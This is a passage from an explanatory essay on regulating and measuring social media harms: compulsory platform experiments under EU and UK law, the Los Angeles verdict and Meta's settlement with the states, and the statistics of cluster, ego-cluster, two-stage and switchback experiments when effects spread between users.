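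The Commission might still get a long experiment by agreement. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding, and these could include running a holdout. Guidelines are a weaker option, because platforms can depart from them if they meet the legal duty in some other way. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that concepts from the *Better Feeds* proposals entered the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors.

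The DSA does more to provide access to experiments that companies have already run. Article 40 lets regulators require a platform to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms. It also lets approved researchers request internal data to study risks to society. The detailed rules for these requests, which took effect on 29 October 2025, give A/B test results as an example of what researchers may request. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, so companies have some reason to take the access rules seriously.

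However, researchers can request only data that the company holds, and they have to know roughly what to ask for. Someone who had never heard of Project Mercury would have struggled to request its results. A public register of experiments, even one with only titles and dates, would make Article 40 much more useful for this purpose.

British law comes closer to compulsory testing. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can require a company to show how its algorithms work while officials watch remotely, including in a test that Ofcom specifies. Such a test could check whether a new account registered to a 13-year-old receives posts about self-harm, but it is poorly suited to comparing the wellbeing of thousands of real users over a year. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also allows ministers to set up a scheme to give researchers access to platform data, but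 data access has the same limit in Britain as in the EU.

The Competition and Markets Authority has a broader power. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets it require a company to vary its usual conduct and perform a specified test, so it could probably compel a randomised A/B test on real users. But the authority's purpose is to promote competition, so it would more naturally test whether a different menu changes which browser people choose than whether a feed makes them anxious. The first companies it designated for special oversight, in October 2025, were Google for search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. None of these powers clearly allows a regulator to order a long randomised test of how a social media feed affects mental health or politics.

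### Objections to compulsory experiments

A holdout may deprive people of something that would have protected them. Suppose a new filter spares one user in 10,000 a serious harm each year. In a holdout of a million people, about 100 would suffer that harm each year because they didn't have the filter. A holdout of 100,000 would reduce the number to about ten, and the platform could still detect effects of about 0.009 SD on outcomes that it logs for everyone.

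Supporters can reply that nobody knows beforehand which changes will protect people. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, a filter that hid toxic posts seemed likely to help but apparently made people more anxious and depressed. Medical researchers face the same difficulty with new drugs, and they use independent boards that can stop a trial once the harm is clear. A law could require similar boards for platform experiments, and could exempt security fixes and the removal of illegal content from the start. Someone would have to police the exemptions, because a company could describe any change it didn't want to measure as a safety feature.

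People may also object to being put in an experiment without their consent. In 2014, Facebook published a study in which its data scientists had altered the emotional tone of some users' feeds for a week. Fortune's *Facebook legally toys with users' emotions in the name of science* (2014) reported that critics accused the company of treating people like lab rats. A holdout is easier to defend because it leaves people with a version that everyone recently had. It would also be strange to require consent to give a change to half of users when a company can give it to all of them without asking.

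That argument works for clicks and time spent, which platforms record anyway. But researchers should get permission before asking people about depression or politics, and get parents' permission too when the participants are children. A law can't require both full consent and a representative sample, because most people will decline, as they did in 2020, and the results will describe the kind of person who agrees to take surveys.

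The *Better Feeds* proposals call for averages over large groups, which limits the privacy risk. The exception is measuring harm to at-risk groups. To find out whether a ranking harms teenagers with eating disorders, a platform has to know which teenagers have them, and many people don't want it to know that. It could ask volunteers to disclose their diagnoses, or it could report results by age without using diagnoses, but would then miss harm concentrated in a small group.

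Companies will say that publication exposes trade secrets. The DSA already lets them ask a regulator to amend a data request on these grounds. The objection is weak for a yearly holdout, since a competitor who reads that users became 0.03 SD less satisfied learns nothing about how to build a feed. It is much stronger against Minnesota's law, which covers tests of features a company may not have released. Delaying publication by a year would protect most product plans and still leave the public far better informed than it is now.

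A company could also comply with the rules but choose measures that make it look good. TikTok's alleged measures of success show how much the results depend on who picks the outcome. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Minnesota HF 4400*, the R Street Institute objected that the original bill let platforms define the "varied set of account holders" who would determine what counts as high quality. R Street's main worry was expensive litigation over vague terms, but the same vagueness would let a platform choose a definition that flattered it. The obvious remedy is for a regulator to set the survey questions and the analysis in advance, as academics do when they preregister a study.

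A subtler way to skew a holdout is to stop maintaining the old version. It will become slow and full of bugs, and the new version will look better simply because it works. This could happen through neglect, without any intention to cheat. *Better Feeds* calls for auditors to check how companies construct their holdouts, and poor maintenance is one of the main things they would need to look for.

The most serious objection is that companies may stop looking for bad news. Meta's documents show that fear of exposure affects its research. In 2023, Meta began a study of 4,000 American teenagers only after what an internal document called a "senior leadership-level legal escalation". One employee didn't want the study to have a catchy acronym because that would make it "sound more interesting when/if it leaks".

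A law that only requires companies to publish the tests they choose to run could make this worse, because they could keep testing clicks and stop asking users about loneliness. They couldn't avoid Minnesota's law by keeping every test below 1,000 users, because with 500 people in each group they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 SD or larger, which is far too coarse for everyday ranking work. The Knight-Georgetown approach handles selective testing better because the company has to run the holdout whatever it expects to find. For that to work, the law would also have to specify what the company must measure, and it would still do nothing to encourage voluntary studies like Project Mercury.

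## The view that companies can be held responsible without isolating each decision

If victims had to isolate the effect of every feature to win in court, a company could protect itself by never measuring those effects. Outsiders can't run most of the necessary tests, and Meta halted Project Mercury after a pilot. Supporters of legal liability therefore want courts to judge the product a child used, with all its features working together.

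Courts have reasoned this way about other products. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), a man had died of lung cancer after breathing in asbestos from several manufacturers' products, and nobody could tell whose fibres had started the tumour. The California Supreme Court ruled that his family didn't have to prove this. They could win by showing that a company's product had contributed substantially to his total dose, and therefore to his risk. Autoplay, notifications and endless feeds might add to a child's hours online in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect because hardly anyone in 1997 doubted that asbestos can cause lung cancer, whereas psychologists still dispute how much social media harms teenagers.

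### Legal tests of causation and what experiments measure

The women in the Lipitor case had to establish both *general causation* (the product can cause this kind of harm) and *specific causation* (it harmed this person). The *substantial factor* test concerns how much the defendant's conduct must have contributed to the harm.

A randomised test is most useful for assessing general causation, and a clearly harmful average effect is good evidence of it. An average near zero is harder to interpret, because the design may have harmed nobody or may have badly harmed a few people in a test too small to detect the harm.

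Average effects are even less help with specific causation. Braghieri and colleagues' estimate for Facebook's arrival, a rise in depression from 25 to 27 percent of students, amounts to a risk ratio of 1.08, which guarantees only a 7 percent chance that Facebook caused a given student's depression. But a plaintiff may be very unlike the average student. Suppose 5 percent of teenagers are vulnerable and use a product heavily:

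| | Risk of depression without the product | Risk with it | Risk ratio | Minimum probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable heavy users (5%) | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 60% |
| Other teenagers (95%) | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0% |
| All teenagers | 10.5% | 12% | 1.14 | 12.5% |

A study of all teenagers would find a small effect, even though the product more likely than not caused the depression of a vulnerable user who became depressed. To use this argument, a lawyer has to show that the client belongs to the vulnerable group and needs measurements of the risks in that group. The 2020 deactivation experiment doesn't provide those measurements because it enrolled adults.

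California's standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The instruction sets no numerical threshold. Conduct normally does not qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. This test still requires a counterfactual, but one that removes all of the negligent conduct together rather than one decision at a time.

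Considering the whole design matters when features can substitute for each other. Suppose a child stays up an extra hour if the app has either autoplay or an endless feed. Removing only one saves no sleep, because the other still keeps the child awake, but removing both saves the hour. Separate user-level tests of each removal would correctly measure an effect of zero, and anyone who added the results would wrongly conclude that the design was harmless. A court that considers the whole design avoids this mistake, but it may blame a harmless feature that appeared alongside a harmful one.

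### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury applied the substantial factor test to Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M., brought a *bellwether* case, which helps both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. She testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and was on social media "all day long" as a child, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

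The features at issue included recommendation algorithms, autoplay and *infinite scroll*, which keeps loading posts so the feed never ends. The Fashion Law's *Design on Trial* explains that the lawsuit blamed the platforms' design rather than users' posts, so Section 230 might not block it. That US law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users publish.

The Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) began with the question, "Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?" Jurors then had to decide whether that negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." None of the form's seven questions named a feature. The court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) contained the same questions about YouTube, and the jury answered yes to all fourteen questions on the two forms.

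The jury split 10–2 on negligent design, foreseeability and harm, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million*. California civil verdicts require only nine of twelve votes. The ten jurors didn't have to agree on a feature, so some may have blamed infinite scroll and others the recommendations. An engineer could not tell from the verdict which feature to change to make Instagram safer.

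The form also relied on two different counterfactuals. Its second question implicitly compared Instagram with the app a careful company would have built, but did not describe that app. The seventh asked whether Meta's failure to warn was a substantial factor, which meant comparing Instagram with the same app plus a warning. The answer depends on what a nine-year-old or her parents would have done after reading the warning. Researchers could study this fairly easily by showing a warning to a random half of parents whose children open accounts. They couldn't test the first comparison until someone specified what the careful company's app would be like.

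The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 percent of it to Meta and 30 percent to Google, YouTube's owner. It also found malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, split the same way, so Meta's share of the $6 million total was $4.2 million. The 70/30 split reflects the jurors' judgement about responsibility, not an estimate of how much each app contributed to the plaintiff's illness.

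MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that the trial judge refused on 9 June to overturn the verdict. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said YouTube would also appeal, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). A Meta spokesperson repeated that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". This claim doesn't contradict the verdict, because the jury blamed two apps and a substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause.

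The appeals may have little to do with the science. The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* notes that they could determine whether traditional product liability extends to digital design at all.

### Whether the verdict outran the science

Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) that social media doesn't appear to be inherently harmful to children, though a small group has serious problems with it. He cites Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who thinks "addiction" may be the right word for the few people who can't stop despite severe impairment, but the wrong word for the vast majority of users. Researchers who reject the label point out that the studies rely on self-reports, and that many heavy users show no clinical impairment unless they had earlier problems. Executives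 of both companies testified at the trial that they did not believe clinical social media addiction exists, according to California Insider's *After Landmark Verdict, Next Trial Over Social Media Harms*.

This is a good argument against the claim that platforms addict most teenagers, but a much weaker one against the verdict. The jury's forms never mention addiction, and the case concerned one person who said she had used these products all day from early childhood. She could fit the first row of the table above even if most teenagers belong in the second. Nesi also argues that keeping the label precise "strengthens the case for platform accountability", because it was the narrow claim about compulsive use that drove the legal action. Masnick quotes this with approval, though it is hard to reconcile with his opposition to the lawsuits.

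Masnick's argument is stronger on remedies. If a company responds to a verdict by changing its product for everyone, the change also burdens teenagers who were never at risk. In the example, they are 95 out of 100 teenagers, and some of them may depend on social media for companionship or support.

The critics are also right that nobody has measured the risk to children like K.G.M. with and without the disputed features. Earlier troubles could explain both a child's heavy use and her depression, and the jurors had to weigh that possibility using testimony and documents. Another jury could reasonably reach a different conclusion about the next plaintiff.

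Masnick also objects that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as design defects. Meta (2025) made a related argument in a complaint about a California law on feeds, saying that its "expressive choices" affect every feed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The phrase comes from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the US Supreme Court treated some feed curation as protected speech.

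The effect of a design feature depends on the content it delivers. Suppose autoplay adds 20 minutes of viewing a day for a teenager with gripping recommendations and none for a teenager with boring ones. The first teenager's extra minutes require both autoplay and the videos, so there is no correct way to divide the 20 minutes between the two. But a test that turns off autoplay and leaves the recommendations alone still measures how much viewing autoplay adds.

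How far design can be separated from content depends on the feature. A block on access after midnight works the same way whatever the posts are about. A ranking weight on comments only favours some posts over others, so Meta's argument is much more persuasive about the weight.

The privacy group EPIC replied to this kind of argument in *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) by treating social media platforms as products. On that view, a company is responsible for its design, as a carmaker is. People who agree on every causal fact could still disagree about who should pay when a harm requires both a company's feature and a stranger's video, because that is a question of law and policy.

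### Cases that do not need an injured person

Governments can often act without proving that a product harmed any particular person. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for endangering children and misleading consumers about safety, and awarded $375 million in civil penalties. In a deception claim, the court mainly compares what a company told the public with what it knew, which may be easier to establish with an internal memo than with an experiment.

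The EU has acted against addictive design using the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce risks. In April 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission objected that TikTok had launched the rewards in France and Spain without first assessing whether they might be addictive. TikTok agreed to withdraw them from the EU, and that August the Commission made the commitment binding. The Commission did single out one design decision, but nobody had to estimate its effect, and TikTok withdrew the rewards too quickly for anyone to study their long-term effects.

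In May 2024 the Commission opened a case against Meta that also covers addictive design. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll and introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night. TikTok can contest the finding before the Commission makes a final decision. The TikTok case groups features together, as the Los Angeles trial did, but the Commission has to show a failure to deal with risk rather than an injury to a particular child.

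### The settlement between Meta and the states

The American states sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that features of Instagram and Facebook drove compulsive use by children and teenagers and that the company misled the public about the risks, according to the California Attorney General's Office. The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later with a settlement. The court entered the settlement as a judgment the same day, as PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reported, so a court can enforce its terms. But because Meta settled and admitted no wrongdoing, no court decided whether any of the features had caused harm.

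Meta's multistate settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion. Bansal and Hendrix report that $12 billion is guaranteed and that roughly $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent restrictions and comparable payments. A separate agreement with Texas brings the potential total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

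The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta* lists many of the new rules for teenagers, and PBS News' *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* distinguishes the defaults from the options:

| Change for teenagers | How it applies |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram | Default; only a parent can relax it |
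| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Default |
| No notifications overnight or during school hours | Default |
| Hidden like and reaction counts | Default |
| No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Ban |
| Feed in time order, without personalisation | Option |
| Autoplay off | Option |

Infinite scroll, a central feature in the Los Angeles case, is missing from the settlement, as Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix.

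Meta had already tested one of these changes, hiding like counts, on its own in a January 2020 experiment called Project Daisy. The experiment followed research that associated fewer likes with worse mental health in some teenagers, particularly girls. Platformer reports that Meta has long called the results inconclusive. The attorneys general presented evidence that the company expected hidden counts to reduce advertising revenue by 1 percent and then declined to make them the default. If the results were inconclusive, the states have secured a change without good evidence that it works. That can still be sensible when a change costs little and is easy to reverse, but the lack of evidence is a good reason to measure its effects.

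The settlement does little to ensure that anyone will measure the effects of Meta's design changes. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, with access to staff, internal documents and raw data. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds. But an auditor can confirm that Instagram locks teenagers out at midnight without learning whether they sleep more. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

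Meta also says it will help establish an independent research foundation and give it data from users who consent, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. This could be valuable, especially because Meta cut back its own research and data sharing after the whistleblower Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021. But data from volunteers can't replace a comparison group, and none of the terms that Bansal and Hendrix describe requires a randomised test or a holdout.

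### Tracing the effects of the settlement

Suppose that American teenagers are less depressed in 2027. Most of the changes in the table are due within four to six months of the settlement, so a simple comparison of 2026 with 2027 could not separate their effects from one another or from the effects of anything else that happened in those years.

One change can also hide the effect of another. Suppose a teenager would spend 180 minutes a day on Instagram with autoplay on and 150 with it off. Under a two-hour limit, the teenager spends 120 minutes either way, so turning off autoplay appears to have no effect on time spent, though it would have saved 30 minutes without the limit. Because autoplay is on by default, the families who turn it off may also already be more careful about screen time.

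Some of the features are not new, and EPIC notes in its analysis of the settlement that most of the requirements resemble existing obligations. If a teenager's account already muted notifications at night, a rule requiring this changes nothing for that teenager, even if muting works well.

Time on Meta's apps could also fall without teenagers spending any less time on social media. Meta's *Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube to Join Us in Supporting Teens* (2026) says that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an interest in saying so, since it wants its rivals to face the same limits, but the claim is plausible. If someone replaces an hour of Instagram with an hour of TikTok, Meta's logs will show an hour less use, which would look like a success. If the rivals accept equivalent rules, Meta must tighten its own time limit and lengthen its night block, which would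 add more changes while researchers were still studying the first set.

Age checks will change who counts as a teenager in the data. In Techdirt's *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026), David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains that Meta must treat some new users as teenagers if they don't complete an age check, even if they say they are adults. Suppose 90 teenagers use Instagram for 100 minutes a day and 10 misclassified adults use it for 40. The average for "teenagers" drops from 100 minutes to 94, though nobody has changed their behaviour.

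Comparing states won't solve these problems. Greene notes that Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not parties to the settlement. But Texas has its own agreement with Meta, and New Mexico has its own verdict against the company. Only Florida is left for comparison, and a single state is a poor guide to how teenagers in the rest of the country would have fared without the settlement. If Meta introduces the same protections everywhere, Florida can't serve as a comparison either.

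The states could have made the effects much easier to trace by requiring Meta to introduce the protections in a random order. Some teenagers would have received the night block first and hidden like counts two months later, and others the reverse. Every teenager would have had every protection within six months, and researchers could have compared the groups until then.

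## Effects that pass between users

Because of spillovers, even a flawless user-level test can miss the total effect of a launch. Suppose people score how pleasant they find a platform, and everyone starts at 10. A new ranking rule makes a person's own feed worse, which costs anyone who has it 1 point. It also leads the people who have it to post more angrily, which costs everybody 2 points times the share of all users who have it. If z is 1 for a person with the rule and 0 for a person without it, and p is that share, then

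score = 10 − z − 2p

| Share of users with the rule | Score with it | Score without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 10 | – |
| 1% | 8.98 | 9.98 | −1 |
| 50% | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Everyone | 7 | – | – |

A full launch lowers everyone's score from 10 to 7, so the total effect is −3. Any user-level test gives −1, however many people it includes, because the angry posts hurt both groups equally and subtracting one group's score from the other's removes that shared effect.

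The spillover does show up in the scores of people without the rule, which fall from 9.98 in a small test to 9 in a large one. But if the small test runs in May and the large one in June, something else may have changed the scores in between, as in any before-and-after comparison. Researchers have therefore designed experiments that vary how much spillover people face.

### Exposure mappings

With n users, a company can assign two versions in 2ⁿ ways, and in principle a person's outcome could differ in every one of them. To get anywhere, researchers assume that a short summary of the assignment is enough. An *exposure mapping* is a rule, eᵢ, that reduces the full list of assignments z = (z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) to the part that matters for person i. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems*, write the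 assumption as

Yᵢ(z) = Yᵢ(eᵢ(z))

This means any two assignments that give person i the same exposure also give them the same outcome. An ordinary user-level test assumes that eᵢ(z) is just zᵢ, the person's own version. In the example, eᵢ(z) is the pair (zᵢ, p). If only friends' posts mattered, it would be zᵢ and the share of i's friends who have the rule.

Someone who accepts the friends version can compare people whose friends all have the rule with people whose friends all lack it. But random assignment puts few people in either group. If a coin toss decides whether each user gets the rule, a user with ten friends has a 1 in 2,048 chance that she and all of them get it, and for a user with a hundred friends the chance is practically zero.

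The mapping could also be wrong. In *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014) doubt that simple mappings are realistic. If you react to what your friends did yesterday, and they were reacting to what their own friends did the day before, people you have never met soon affect you. We expect spillovers because people react to their friends, which is also a reason to expect the effects to spread beyond direct friends.

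### Randomising clusters of friends

*Graph cluster randomisation* puts friends in the same group. Analysts first map who interacts with whom, using records of messages, comments or shares. An algorithm then divides the map into clusters with many ties inside them and few between them. Software randomly assigns each cluster one of two versions, and everyone in the cluster gets that version. Analysts then compare the two sets of clusters.

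If a user and their friends are spread across three clusters, the chance that they all get the new version is 1 in 8. *Graph cluster randomization* (2013), which introduced the method, shows that assigning whole clusters can give far more precise estimates than assigning individual users when analysts want to compare fully exposed people. But the clusters have to follow real friendships. According to *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026), the chance halves with every extra cluster that a person's contacts belong to, and is about one in a million for someone with contacts in 20 clusters.

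Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, used this method on about 370 million users, divided into 73,340 clusters (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*). The clustering algorithm starts with each user in a separate cluster and repeatedly moves users into neighbouring clusters where they have unusually strong ties, with a penalty for joining a cluster that is already large. The average cluster had 5,045 people and the largest had 249,319. Even so, only 44.7 percent of shares stayed within a cluster.

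A leak of this size makes the cluster test miss much of the effect. Suppose that in the opening example only friends' posts matter, so a person loses 2 points times the share of their friends who have the rule. If 40 percent of friendships fall within clusters and half the clusters get the rule, then 70 percent of the friends of people with the rule also have it, compared with 30 percent of the friends of people without it. The two groups score 7.6 and 9.4, so the cluster test gives −1.8, which is better than −1 but still well short of −3.

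If people see angry posts from the whole platform, as in the original example, using clusters doesn't help. Both sets of clusters have the same p, so the test gives −1 again.

### The price of clusters

People in a cluster tend to resemble each other, because they share a town, a language or a hobby. A thousand of them therefore provide less information than a thousand strangers. For clusters of equal size, the standard correction is the *design effect*,

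1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same one. For clusters of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is about 11. A million users then count as about 91,000. Detecting an effect of 0.01 SD, which takes 160,000 people per group in a user-level test, takes about 1.8 million.

Enlarging the clusters doesn't solve this problem. With a correlation of 0.01 within clusters, a cluster never provides more information than 100 independent people, even if it contains millions. Small clusters lose less precision but let more effects pass between them. Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020) examined this trade-off in *Network experimentation at scale*, using a Facebook network of about two billion nodes. They found that clusters of very unequal size contained more of the ties between users than equal-sized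 clusters did, with similar precision.

Analysts can recover some of the lost precision by adjusting for people's earlier behaviour, much as the 2020 election researchers did with earlier survey answers. In a Kuaishou test, the interval for the effect on how many users were still active a week later ran from −0.32 to 0.66 percent after 28 days. The adjustment narrowed it to between 0.001 and 0.244 percent, about as much as having sixteen times as many clusters would. The same adjustment would also make a user-level test more precise, so a clustered test would still be less precise than a user-level one.

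### Ego clusters

LinkedIn's network is too tightly connected to divide cleanly. *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues, 2019) reports that splitting it into 10,000 clusters of similar size left the average member with about 80 percent of their connections outside their own cluster. LinkedIn therefore chose to contain spillovers only around selected people.

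The procedure selects people, called *egos*, and identifies each one's contacts. For each ego, software assigns the contacts as a group to either the new version or the old one, with equal probability. Analysts then compare only the egos, grouped by which version their contacts got. If every ego keeps the old version, the difference between the groups is the spillover alone. If each ego gets the same version as their contacts, the difference is the total effect, provided that people beyond the direct contacts don't affect the ego.

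Most of the people in such an experiment are left out of the comparison, since about 200,000 egos require 10 million people. Each ego's cluster may also lack some of their contacts, because a person who knows two egos can belong to only one cluster. If each ego loses 20 percent of their contacts this way, and half of those lost contacts have the new version anyway, then 90 percent of an ego's contacts have the new version when the cluster was assigned it, and 10 percent do when it wasn't. The test then captures 80 percent of the spillover, if spillover grows in proportion to the share of contacts with the new version.

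A test at LinkedIn found an effect between users that a user-level test would have missed. A new feed showed people posts that they were more likely to comment on or share, but less likely to engage with in other ways. In an earlier user-level test, people with this feed were 5 percent less engaged. The ego-cluster test measured the engagement of users, called egos, who all kept the old feed while the contacts of some of them got the new one. Egos whose contacts got the new feed became 3.1 percent more engaged. If the two figures measure the same thing and can be added, a launch would have lowered engagement by about 2 percent rather than 5. The 3.1 percent estimate is not very secure, with a p-value of 0.03 from about 80,000 egos.

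Choosing which contacts to include takes some judgement. LinkedIn's analysts preferred to include only people whose posts had appeared in the ego's feed in the past 90 days, since many listed contacts never appear there. These relationships change quickly, so the company advised against using clusters more than a month old. Ego clusters are therefore a poor way to follow an effect that takes a year to appear. *Improving Ego-Cluster for Network Effect Measurement* (2023) describes a newer version of the company's tool that checks how stable the network is and how many contacts each cluster has lost.

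### The same change tested both ways

The best evidence that spillovers matter in practice comes from companies that simultaneously ran user-level and cluster tests of the same change. Kuaishou did this with a set of changes meant to make people share more videos. Karrer and colleagues report two such comparisons at Facebook. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) reports one at Airbnb.

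| Change | Outcome | User-level test | Cluster test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou: easier sharing | Shares | +7.8% | +26.6% |
| Facebook Stories: emojis behind a button | Emoji replies that creators received | +0.7% (±2.4) | −6.4% (±0.9) |
| Facebook Jobs: boost for jobs with few applicants | Applications to jobs that had none | +71.8% (±5.1) | +49.7% (±17.8) |
| Airbnb: higher fees for hosts | Bookings per listing | −0.345 | about −0.28 |

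At Kuaishou, people who receive a video often send one back, and the user-level test missed most of this effect. Even the cluster test's estimate of 26.6 percent is probably too low. Min and colleagues note that 90 percent of shares in the cluster test stayed within the same experimental group, but that figure excludes shares with people outside the experiment, which covered only 2 percent of users. Counting all shares, fewer than half stayed within a cluster. If the spillover grows in proportion to the fraction of contacts who have the change, I roughly extrapolate that a full launch would have raised sharing by something like 50 percent, so a cluster test might still fall far short of the total effect.

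In the Stories experiment, Facebook replaced a row of emojis under each story with a single button that opened them. Both the user-level test and the cluster test showed that viewers with the new design sent about 24 percent fewer emoji replies. But creators receive replies from viewers in both groups, so the user-level test detected no change in the number creators received. The cluster test detected a 6.4 percent fall.

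Every reply sent is also received, so after a full launch, replies received should have fallen by about 24 percent, the same as replies sent. The cluster test found only about a quarter of that drop, in clusters that held about 40 percent of the relevant ties. It correctly showed that creators would lose replies, which the user-level test had hidden, but its estimate was much too small.

The Jobs and Airbnb tests instead overestimated the effects of the changes. When Facebook boosted jobs that had no applicants, people with the boost applied to them first, leaving fewer such jobs for the control group. On Airbnb, guests who avoided a listing with a higher fee could book one without it, so the control group gained some of what the treatment group lost. Holtz and colleagues attribute 19.76 percent of the user-level estimate to this.

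Karrer and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, not as a representative sample of platform changes, and they expect that many changes at Facebook don't need a cluster test. When spillovers are weak, a user-level test is usually more accurate, because the precision lost by clustering outweighs the small reduction in bias.

### Assigning whole countries

Few friendships cross national borders, so a company could contain most spillovers by giving a change to some countries and not others. Companies often launch country by country already. If they chose the order at random, analysts could compare countries much as they do in a staggered launch, without worrying that the company had picked the early countries for a reason.

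However, there are few countries to assign. Suppose a company puts ten in each group, and the correlation between users' outcomes within a country is 0.01. Each country then provides at most as much information as 100 independent people, so even an experiment on a billion users is no more precise than a user-level test with 1,000 people per group. It could reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 SD or larger, which for affective polarisation is about six years of the American trend. With so few countries, chance could also easily put most of those with an election or a recession in the same group. Measuring the outcome for several years beforehand would help, as would pairing similar countries and randomly assigning one from each pair to each group.

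As a compromise, Facebook's Jobs experiment assigned *commuting zones*, areas within which people typically live and work. There are fewer than 20,000 of them in the world. They suit a job market, because people mostly apply for jobs near home, but they suit political argument less well, because a person in one city can easily anger someone in another. Even with that many zones, the interval was more than three times as wide as the user-level one.

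Bak-Coleman and colleagues wrote that they knew of no social media trial that had put all of a person's friends and family on the same version. That is right if "all" is taken strictly, and no experiment on polarisation described here has come close. But LinkedIn's egos had most of their relevant contacts on one version, so the obstacle is more the cost of such a trial and the willingness to run it than whether it is possible.

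### Varying the share of people treated

If everybody in a cluster has the same version, analysts can't separate the effect of a person's own version from the effect of other people's (*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, 2020). In the opening example, a setting that let users opt out of the rule would save them the 1 point that comes from their own version, but not the 2 that come from other people's.

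A *two-stage design* separates the two effects. The company first randomly assigns each group, such as a town, a share of people to treat. It then randomly picks that share of people within each town. Suppose that the formula from the opening example applies within each town and that towns don't affect each other:

| Share of the town with the rule | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
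| 25% | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 8.5 |

Comparing neighbours with and without the rule in the same town gives −1 point, the effect of a person's own version. Among people without the rule, the outcome is 1 point lower in towns where the share of people with the rule is 50 percentage points higher, which implies a drop of 2 points as the share rises from 0% to 100%. Adding the two gives an estimated effect of −3 points for a full launch, although no town had one.

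That last step assumes the effect is linear. If users tolerate angry posts until 80 percent of the town has the rule and then leave in large numbers, neither town would show that jump. Adding towns at 0, 50 and 100 percent would reveal such a threshold, but each added percentage leaves fewer towns to test the others.

Facebook's side-by-side tests randomise some parts of the network by cluster and the rest by user. A gap between the two estimates is evidence of spillovers. *Causal Inference under Network Interference Using a Mixture of Randomized Experiments* (2023) proposes a version that assigns one of the two methods to each part of the network by coin toss, then combines both to estimate the total effect.

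### Switching everyone back and forth

When everyone affects everyone else, a company can compare different times instead of different people, which doesn't require a map of friendships. In a *switchback* experiment, it divides the calendar into periods, such as days, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether everybody gets the new version or the old one. In the opening example, the average score would be 7 on days with the rule and 10 on days without it, a difference of −3.

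This works only if effects disappear when the period ends. Suppose the angry posts do half their harm on the same day and half on the next. Days with the rule then average 7.5 and days without it average 9.5, because half of all days follow a day with the rule. The switchback therefore gives −2. The company could switch weekly and discard the first day of each week, but it would have only 52 periods in a year.

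Holtz and colleagues point out that Airbnb's guests often return over days or weeks before they book, so a switchback would show them both versions while they are making one decision. A feature that appears and vanishes would also confuse people. Switchbacks are close to useless for studying political hostility, which may take years to build up.

No experimental design is best for every platform. Shekhar and Howard scored six designs for bias, precision and running costs, using public datasets with partly simulated spillovers. User-level randomisation scored best for a set of advertising data, switchbacks for one set of recommendation data and clusters for another. The results depend on the weight given to each criterion, but they show that a company needs some idea of how a change's effects will spread before it picks a design.

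### Sealing the groups off

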